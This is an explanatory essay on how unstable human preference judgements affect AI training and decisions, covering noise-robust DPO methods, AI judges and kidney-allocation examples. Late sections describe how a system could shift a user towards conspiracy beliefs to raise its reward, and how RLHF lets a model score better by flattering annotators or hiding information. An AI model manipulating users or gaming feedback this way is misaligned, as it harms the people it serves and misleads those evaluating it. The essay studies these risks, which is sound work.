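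A developer can save money by asking a third time only when the first two answers differ. This gives the same result as always asking three times, but takes an average of 2.3 questions for someone with 80% stability.

The repeats should also fall on different days. Averaging three answers from one sitting can reduce the effect of slips, but not the effect of a priority that lasts for the whole sitting. However, many people don't come back, as happened in the housing survey described earlier.

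### Repeats or new comparisons?

For a model trained on many people's answers, new comparisons usually help more than repeats. With a swap error of τ, a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2τ)² times as many comparisons as with error-free answers, which is 2.8 times as many if τ is 20%. Taking the majority of three answers to each comparison cuts that error to about 10%, so the developer needs only 1.6 times as many comparisons, but 4.8 times as many answers. At other error rates, taking the majority of three requires between 1.3 and 3 times as many answers as using single answers.

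Repeating pairs can be worthwhile, however, if new ones are expensive to prepare. With a 20% swap error, this happens once preparing a pair costs about 1.7 times as much as judging it. A computer can generate descriptions of kidney patients for almost nothing, but two long medical reports that an expert has to check first could easily pass that threshold.

Test sets need more answers per item, because researchers treat each item's label as the standard for judging a model. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that for many common metrics even five to ten responses per item are too few. The responses come from a team of human evaluators and from each model, so this isn't a recommendation to ask one person ten times.

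Stanford AIMS Lab recommends, more generally, finding the largest source of variation before deciding what data to buy. If one annotator favours longer answers, collecting more judgements from that annotator won't remove the bias, but adding other annotators might.

For most training data, it is therefore sensible to collect almost entirely new comparisons and repeat only a small random sample. The repeats measure how unstable the answers are and provide the estimate of swap error that some training methods need.

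### Choosing questions that people can answer

Active learning uses a person's previous answers to choose the next question, in order to learn their preferences from fewer questions. A simple version chooses the comparison for which the current model's prediction is least certain. As the model improves, these are increasingly comparisons that the person also finds hard to decide, so the method concentrates its questions where answers are least stable.

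*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, the robot can rule out half the range by asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but the owner can't tell these speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular method of choosing questions, gives its highest possible score to a choice between two identical options.

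They recommend choosing the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the person's priorities

Suppose a researcher thinks a participant is equally likely to put years of life or dependents first. The researcher can't predict how the participant will choose between two nearly identical patients, but knowing the participant's priorities wouldn't help, so the answer reveals nothing about those priorities. A choice between a patient who would gain 20 more years and one with three more dependents is just as hard for the researcher to predict, but the participant can answer it firmly, and the answer shows which priority comes first.

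If the participant answers in line with their priorities 90% of the time, one answer provides 0.53 bits of information. At 55%, it provides 0.007 bits, so the researcher would need more than 70 such answers to learn as much.

In a user study with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and, in the simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour that the software learned from them. Bıyık and colleagues didn't repeat any questions, so we don't know whether people would answer the easier ones more consistently.

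### What happens when preferences change

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning on simulated people whose answers varied in different ways. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons, and most scored each option with a weighted sum of features. One active method chose the comparison closest to a tie, and a Bayesian method chose by information gain.

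| How the answers varied | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Random noise in each answer, so close calls wavered most | The Bayesian method did better even with a lot of noise; the closest-to-a-tie method lost its advantage as noise grew |
| Weights varied randomly from one comparison to the next | Neither method did better unless the variation was small |
| Weights changed once, five features | The Bayesian method often recovered and overtook random questions within 10 to 20 comparisons |
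| Weights changed once after 20 or 30 comparisons, ten features | Both methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse |

A change in a person's priorities does extra harm in active learning because the old answers also determined which questions came next. After the change, the method is still refining its estimate of preferences the person no longer has.

Real participants probably resemble the first row most closely, since they waver mainly on close calls and their preferences drift only modestly over two weeks. That favours choosing questions by information gain rather than at random. But in the simulations, active learning has little or no advantage when a person decides by if-then rules and the model assumes a weighted sum. Half of the people interviewed about kidney allocation described thresholds or other non-linear rules, so the benefit in practice may be small.

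Easy questions can quickly show which features matter to someone, but a survey that avoids hard cases can't show how people resolve them, and a policy has to handle those cases too. Such a survey would also make people's judgements look more stable than they are. A developer who uses active learning should therefore set aside some randomly chosen comparisons for testing.

### Letting people say "about equal"

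A forced choice turns indifference into a random vote. Bıyık and colleagues offer an "About Equal" option and extend the Bradley-Terry model to cover it. The extended model has one new number, δ, which sets how large a difference has to be before people notice it:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

When δ is zero, this becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the predictions for δ = 1, the value used in the simulations.

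| Score gap | Forced choice: higher / lower | With the option: higher / lower | About equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 27% / 27% | 46% |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 73% / 5% | 22% |
| 4 | 98% / 2% | 95% / 1% | 4% |

When the two scores differ by 2, allowing ties cuts choices of the lower-scoring alternative from 12% to 5%. The model can also learn from a tie that the two scores are close.

In simulations of four robot tasks, offering an "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers, but the simulated users followed the formula exactly. Real people may choose the option to save effort. Their use of such options isn't very stable, judging by the "unsure" answers in the 1980 election survey.

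The wording of the answer options also matters. "About equal" suits someone who is indifferent, but not someone who finds two patients impossible to compare. A survey could offer "equally good" and "I can't decide" as separate answers.

### Asking for strength and reasons

Asking how strongly someone prefers an answer takes one extra click and helps indicate whether they would choose it again. Strong preferences appeared more stable than slight ones in the small three-day retest of AI-written answers, which fits the wider evidence that people choose more consistently when they are more confident.

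Asking for reasons costs much more and doesn't reliably make answers steadier. In Zaller and Feldman's telephone survey, people who discussed both sides before answering changed their answers more often. Participants in Wu's experiment readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

Keswani and colleagues, who ran the larger kidney study, argue that researchers need people's reasoning as well as their choices, because even choices collected over several sessions may not show why a person's answers changed. If someone explains that they used to ignore waiting time but now think it unfair to do so, the change looks deliberate. If they give the same reasons both times but reach different answers, they are more likely to be applying the same rule inconsistently.

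### Who and what do filters remove?

Dropping unsteady annotators makes a dataset look cleaner, but consistency alone doesn't distinguish careless annotators from those who found the choices difficult. In the larger kidney study, dropping the 153 participants who were unsteady on both measures would remove 38% of the sample of 404. Dropping everyone in the less steady half on the repeated scenarios would also remove 55 people whose session models were steady.

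A developer who did this would report higher accuracy because the people who are hardest to predict would no longer be counted, even though the model had become no better at predicting them. The remaining people could also hold different views from the full sample, since reliability differed between demographic groups in the conjoint surveys, and dropping the less consistent annotators changed some of the PluriHarms verdicts.

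Filtering annotators on a few repeated comparisons also produces many errors. Suppose a developer repeats ten ordinary comparisons and drops anyone who gives the same answer on fewer than seven. A typical annotator, with 75% retest agreement, would fail this test 22% of the time, and someone answering at random would pass it 17% of the time.

Repeating easy comparisons works much better for catching people who aren't paying attention, and it doesn't penalize those who find hard questions hard. Participants in the kidney study gave the same answer to easy comparisons about 98.5% of the time. If the developer repeats ten of them and drops anyone who changes two or more answers, about 1% of people this consistent would be dropped, and about 1% of people answering at random would be kept. For AI-written text, the developer could create easy pairs by adding a serious error to one copy of an answer.

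Developers can also filter out weak preferences while keeping all the annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a study that did this and kept only 291 of 821 usable judgements. The resulting model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, but nobody tested it on the slight preferences and ties that made up the other 65% of judgements.

Giving the 382 slight preferences less weight, instead of discarding them, would have kept the information they contained. The value of a label for training is roughly proportional to 2A − 1, where A is retest agreement. On the study's own retest figures, a slight preference was worth about 36% as much as a strong one, so the 382 were worth about 137 strong ones. The 36% figure is uncertain because the retest was so small, but discarding an answer only makes sense if it is worth almost nothing.

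### Training methods that expect errors

Several methods correct for errors during training. Most build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than before training. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies as it does for a reward model, so the loss for each comparison is

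L(A over B) = −log P(A over B)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjust the loss to allow for swap errors. If the annotator reported preferring A, the new loss is

robust loss = [(1 − τ) × L(A over B) − τ × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2τ)

The subtraction makes the errors cancel out on average. Suppose 15% of labels are swapped and the model gives the person's true preference a 75% chance. The ordinary loss for a correct label is 0.29. The robust loss is 0.05 for a correct label and 1.62 for a swapped one, so its average is 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 1.62, which is also about 0.29.

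To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and swapped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average review scored 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the robust version, the same score as ordinary DPO without swapped labels. On the Anthropic dataset, for the larger of two models, robust DPO improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model, and ordinary DPO improved it by 46%.

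The film-review test suited the method unusually well. Chowdhury and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal scores and then swapped labels at random, whereas real people change their answers mostly when the two options are close. The method also assumes a single known error rate for every comparison, although developers can try several rates and keep the one that works best.

If people waver because their preferences are weak, the robust loss exaggerates those preferences, just as the correction for swap error does. Setting the rate τ too high is also risky. If τ is 15% but more than 85% of the labels for some kind of comparison favour the same answer, the model can keep lowering the loss by widening the score gap without limit.

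### Letting the error rate vary

Newer methods drop the assumption that every comparison has the same error rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict each pair's error rate from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and the model's own scores. Their loss is the negative logarithm of

(1 − τ) × P(A over B) + τ × P(B over A)

where τ now differs from pair to pair. A pair with a predicted error rate of 50% has no effect on training, and one with a higher rate pushes the model towards the answer that the annotator rejected.

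This fits the evidence better than a constant error rate, but it still treats wavering as an error in an otherwise firm judgement. Xu and colleagues attribute the errors to outside causes such as distraction or tampering. Their theoretical guarantee also depends on estimating the error rates accurately, which is difficult when each pair has only one label.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a reliability weight, from 1 (trust the label) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model's preference clearly contradicts the annotator's label. When 10% to 30% of labels were swapped, the method beat ordinary DPO trained on labels without added swaps, and its win rate did not fall as the share of swaps grew.

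Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose we know the true score gap d between two answers, and a label is equally likely to be genuine or swapped. Even the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

At a gap of 0.2, this is 45%, close to a coin toss. It falls to 12% at a gap of 2 and 2% at a gap of 4. Finding every swapped label in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would take gaps of roughly 11.5 or more, and hardly any real comparisons are that one-sided.

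A sincere minority view can look like an error. If most annotators prefer polite answers and one reliably prefers blunt ones, the model may confidently contradict that person's labels, and a method that corrects suspected errors may reverse them. The developer could avoid this by repeating the questions where the model most strongly contradicts the annotator. Someone who made a slip will probably change their answer, while someone with an unusual preference will probably repeat it. If the developer can repeat only a few questions, these may be the best ones to choose.

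### Giving recent answers more weight

If people's priorities have changed, the older answers may be accurate records of preferences they no longer hold. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, handle this by multiplying each comparison's loss by a discount that shrinks with age:

weighted loss = γ^(T − t − 1) × L(A over B)

Here t is the time the person answered, T is the present time, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95 and time is measured in days, an answer loses half its weight in about two weeks. The method needs a date for every answer and assumes that the total change in preferences is limited, though the change can be sudden.

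This method clearly outperformed ones that ignored time in tests with simulated drift, and it matched ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same. Son and colleagues created the drift by, for example, switching from one reward model to another partway through the data, which is a much cleaner change than anything in the kidney studies.

Discounting older answers does more harm when data are scarce. Suppose a participant completes five sessions of 60 answers, and each session counts half as much as the next. The 300 answers then give about as much precision as 170 equally weighted ones. Discounting isn't worth the lost precision if the person's priorities haven't changed. It does even more harm if the person gets tired and answers less carefully later on, because the later answers get the most weight.

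Recency weighting is also limited because much of the disagreement in the housing survey appeared within a single sitting, and discounting older answers cannot remove that disagreement.

| Method | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Random errors at one known rate | Exaggerates weak preferences |
| Pair-specific error rates (Xu and colleagues) | Features of the pair predict errors | Misleads if the predictions are wrong |
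| Reliability weights (Luo and colleagues) | Most labels are right, and the model can spot clear errors | Reverses sincere minority views |
| Recency weighting (Son and colleagues) | Recent answers best reflect current preferences | Wastes older answers or favours tired ones |

Keswani and colleagues recommend giving recent choices more weight when people change their minds, and using noise-robust training when their choices vary randomly. But one dataset can contain both kinds of change, and researchers often can't tell from choices alone which kind a particular person is undergoing.

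### Are AI judges a steadier substitute?

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, and these judges can be very consistent when retested. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. They measured retest reliability for 16 of the judges at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human verdicts, reliability averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

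Two of the most consistent judges also had the strongest position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988, but both strongly favoured answers in one position. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position equally often. Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time (a position bias of 0.192), and Gemini did so about 63% of the time (0.125). A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect retest reliability, but its choices would not show which answer was better.

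Position bias is avoidable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost none, and a developer can check any judge for it by showing each pair in both orders. This doubles the number of judgements but serves the same purpose as swapping the patients' sides in the kidney studies.

AI judges are much less consistent when their output includes randomness. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight models three times each under identical settings. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of MT-Bench cases.

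In a separate task, the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their source. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Removing the randomness made each model give the same answer every time, including when it was wrong, and accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average single run.

Even an unbiased and repeatable judge may not share the preferences of the person it replaces. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to each user's stored memories identified the answer the user strongly preferred only 59.6% of the time. The judge was also much more likely than the users to favour answers that used those memories.

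## Which answer should an AI system follow when a person's answers differ?

The best rule depends on how consistent the person's answers are and who bears the consequences. If someone nearly always picks the same patient when a comparison is repeated, a system can usually follow their most frequent answer. If they are almost evenly split and the choice affects other people, it is better to ask again. If the split remains, the system can treat the choice as a tie or let a human decide.

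Deciding what a system should do is a separate problem from predicting what a person will say. If someone chooses Patient A over Patient B for a kidney 55% of the time, predicting A every time is the most accurate strategy, but it doesn't follow that Patient A should always get the kidney.

### How a 55% preference becomes a fixed rule

Suppose a hospital builds a system from one person's choices, and then has to decide who gets a kidney in each of 1,000 pairs of patients just like A and B. The person would have given about 550 of the kidneys to patients like A. The table shows how the system would divide the kidneys if it used the person's answers in different ways.

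| What the system follows | Kidneys for patients like A | Kidneys for patients like B |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer, or the latest | 1,000 (55% chance) or 0 (45% chance) | 0 or 1,000 |
| The most frequent of many answers | 1,000 | 0 |
| The answer the person would give after reflection | Depends on where reflection leads | Depends on where reflection leads |
| A lottery that matches the person's frequencies | About 550 | About 450 |
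| No answer: the person decides each case | About 550 | About 450 |

A system that always follows the person's more likely answer turns a slight lean toward A into a rule that A always wins. If the person is indifferent, they lose nothing, but patients like B lose every kidney they would have received. If the developer asks only once, they have a 45% chance of getting the opposite rule.

In kidney exchanges, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes how to turn people's judgements into weights for different kinds of patient. The algorithm uses these weights only to break ties between plans that achieve the maximum number of transplants. In simulations, changing the weights made little difference unless it changed the order in which they ranked the kinds of patient. A 55% preference and a 95%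 preference give the same order, so they could have much the same effect on who gets a kidney.

RLHF can also exaggerate a slight preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a formula for the simple case of two possible outputs. After ideal training, the probability of each output y is proportional to

(starting probability of y) × (share of choices favouring y)^(1/β)

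where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is neutral and β is 0.1, a 55% preference becomes an 88% chance of producing the favoured output, and a 60% preference becomes 98%.

Setting β to 1 preserves the 55% only if the starting model is equally likely to produce either output. If it already produces the favoured output 99% of the time, the trained model will produce the other one less than 1% of the time, even though the person chose it 45% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and warns that it could make a model discard minority opinions completely.

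### The first answer, the latest or the most frequent

The best argument for following the latest answer is that people have authority over their own preferences, and the latest answer is the one they hold now. They have also had the most time to learn by then. But an earlier answer may have been a deliberate attempt to constrain later choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her original instruction was pointless. The latest answer is also close to random when a person would choose one option 55% of the time and the other 45%.

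The first answer at least comes before the person tires of the survey and before any system trained on their answers can influence them. The main objection to following it is that this gives the person no room to learn. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

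Following the most frequent answer cancels out occasional slips and gives no day extra weight. But it can also override a change of mind made for a good reason. In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues told participants that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average. Some then counted a patient's waiting time only if it fell in that range. If someone had chosen A eight times before learning this and B twice afterwards, the system would still follow A.

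One compromise is to combine the answers. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values, as explained in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). But the weights are hard to choose, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that this approach treats a person as a series of separate selves and ignores what unites them. Whatever the weights, the combined answer must still favour one patient, because only one can have the kidney.

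### What the person would say on reflection

A system could instead aim for the answer the person would give if they knew more and thought harder. This would remove the effects of ignorance, haste and mood without favouring the answer given on any particular date. It is probably the most attractive option in principle.

Nobody can observe that answer, so someone has to decide how much information and thought are enough. Real reflection doesn't always produce a stable or confident answer. Voters who discussed both sides of an issue before answering were less consistent than those who answered first. In the kidney interviews, six of the 20 people remained unsure of their judgements. One chose a patient because ten more years could let a child reach adulthood before losing a parent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

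Reflection could also lead the same person to different conclusions, depending on which considerations they encountered first. A developer who picked one of these conclusions would be making a moral choice on the person's behalf.

### Drawing lots

The case for a lottery is based on fairness to the patients. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies the philosopher John Broome's argument that when several people have a claim to something scarce, giving each of them a chance respects those claims, even though some will go without. If A always wins, patients like B have no chance.

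However, this argument doesn't support a lottery that matches the chooser's frequencies. If the two patients have equally strong claims, each should have a 50% chance, however one person answered. A matching lottery would also reproduce mistakes. In the easy kidney scenarios, up to 1% of answers favoured the patient whom nearly everyone else rejected, and a matching lottery would give that patient up to a 1% chance of getting the kidney.

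If someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a system that always follows that answer will match their next one 85% of the time. A lottery that picks each answer as often as the person gives it will match about 75% of the time. A more defensible lottery would apply only to close calls and would base the odds on the patients' claims.

### Giving no answer

If someone's answers are split, the system could ask again or leave the decision to a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best.

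Of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation, 13 thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Many said that a human should make the final decision.

The main objection is that somebody still has to decide, and that person's answers vary too. If a doctor is split 55 to 45, leaving each case to the doctor has about the same effect as a 55–45 lottery, but without anyone acknowledging the role of chance. A doctor can at least find out more about the patients and explain the decision to them. But the responsibility is a burden, and one interviewee liked the idea of trusting a fairly programmed computer so as not to feel guilty.

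### Tired, or clearer?

In their larger study, Keswani and colleagues argue that which answer a system should follow depends on why the person's answer changed. They argue that a system should take into account legitimate changes, such as those caused by learning or reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by fatigue or a lapse of attention.

The distinction is hard to apply even to the study's own participants. Some of them came to rely on fewer features. If they were tired and looking for a shortcut, their earlier answers are the better guide, but if they had worked out what really mattered to them, the later ones are. A participant who now looks only at years of life would make the same choices in either case, so the choices can't show which explanation is right.

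Other evidence is mixed. Tiredness from one session should have worn off by the next if they were at least a day apart, though boredom with the whole study might not have. But these participants later said that more features had influenced them than they had apparently used, which would be odd if they had consciously decided that the extra ones didn't matter.

In a follow-up interview, after the participant has rested, a researcher could point out a feature that the participant had stopped using and ask whether it should count. Someone who had been taking a shortcut would probably say yes, while someone whose view had become clearer could explain why not.

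Keswani and colleagues also suggest two ways to treat participants who kept using many features and changing their answers. If their preferences are still forming, researchers should show them more scenarios and wait. If they simply prefer to weigh everything in each case, the system could follow their current preferences while showing them where they had contradicted themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values can drift, or change because people choose to live differently, without becoming better informed. Such changes are neither learning nor error. Suppose someone becomes a parent and starts giving priority to patients with children. This might be a bias, or they might have learned from parenthood what a child loses when a parent dies. Some people in the kidney interviews worried that being parents had biased them, and hoped that AI would be more objective. Deciding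 whether a change is legitimate is therefore partly a moral judgement, which the developer cannot settle by retesting.

### When the system changes the answers

A system that people use every day can change their preferences as well as record them, and then learn from the changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues study this by adapting the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning so that the system's actions can alter how the person scores outcomes.

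In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. After three theories, his total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

Following Bob's latest preferences is worse. By the end he approves of everything the system did, including the first step, so the system is rewarded from the first step for converting him. Following his first preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to have doubts.

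Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious target allows an action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider that action at least as good as doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system does nothing.

When the same rule is applied to allocating a kidney, the result depends on what happens if the system does nothing. If the kidney would go to waste, someone who favours Patient A on Monday and Patient B on Thursday would still prefer either transplant to none on both days, so the rule allows both and doesn't choose between them. If Patient A is already next in line, the rule forbids giving the kidney to B, because the person favoured A on Monday.

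Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to following a person's latest preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn a better score by flattering them or hiding information. Wu's participants seldom objected when a screen attributed the wrong choice to them, which suggests that people could easily miss such influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying people's preferences can't show whether a system respected their agency or shaped what they came to want.

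But avoiding all influence would rule out good influence too. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The mathematics of Bob's example would be the same if the system talked him out of a conspiracy theory. We judge the two cases differently because of what he comes to believe and how the system persuades him, but the scores include neither.

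Tomašev and colleagues also model what happens when an assistant relies on a running average of its user's past values. The user's values move towards what suits their changing circumstances, but the assistant pulls them back towards the average. If circumstances change at a steady rate, and we ignore random fluctuations and differences between people, their equations imply that the user's values will lag behind by

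1 + α/λ

times as much as they would without the assistant. Here α is the strength of the pull and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its average. If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, the lag triples. If λ is 0.5, it grows by only 20%.

A system that weights old answers heavily could therefore slow down changes the person would otherwise have made. The model is simple, though, and nobody has measured α or λ in real users. It also assumes that some set of values fits the circumstances best, which is debatable for a question like who should get a kidney.

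### Are preferences the wrong target?

The problem may be following preferences at all. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because people's preferences come from their values and reasons. When someone's preferences conflict, we need to look at those values and reasons to decide what to do.

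"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, negotiated by the people the system affects. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respecting the user's values and letting them change. A system that allocates kidneys might follow a published policy that patients, doctors and the public had agreed on. If one person chose an option 55% of the time, that would then be a small piece of evidence about what the policy should be.

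Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works this way to some extent. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally like to receive it.

One reply is that people's judgements about standards are unstable too. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney, not whom they would give it to, and the answers still changed. The PluriHarms annotators who scored reworded prompts so differently were also applying a standard, because they were rating harm. Asking about norms instead of preferences changes what the answers are evidence of, but doesn't make them more consistent. Written reasons might help more, because other people can examine and object to them.

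*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that matching preferences is the wrong goal, but warns that even a fair negotiation can produce bad norms if the people negotiating hold harmful values. It proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation could override. That would prevent the worst outcomes, but someone would have to set the standard, and it would rarely help with a choice between two deserving kidney patients.

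### The case for following preferences anyway

The best defence of preference-based training is that many everyday comparisons are clear and people answer them consistently. Its critics largely accept this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people generally know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one AI-written answer is clearly better than the other.

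For clear comparisons, which answer the system follows hardly matters. The table shows how often the first and latest answers will both match the person's usual answer, assuming the answers are independent.

| Chance of giving the usual answer | Chance that the first and latest answers both match it |
|---|---|
| 99% (easy kidney scenarios) | 98% |
| 86% (controversial kidney scenarios) | 74% |
| 55% | 30% |

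We don't know how many comparisons in AI training data are this clear. The small retest of AI-written answers found only 68% agreement, and the randomly generated pairs in the conjoint surveys weren't mostly easy. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that a better statistical model of noise would be enough to handle unclear comparisons, because an answer that reflects no preference needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording.

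Even so, the defence works fairly well when the person choosing is also the one affected by the result. Someone who wavers between two chatbot answers probably finds both acceptable, and can ask for another if the system picks the wrong one. The defence works much less well when a close choice affects someone else, because the chooser's indifference is no evidence of how much the other person stands to lose.
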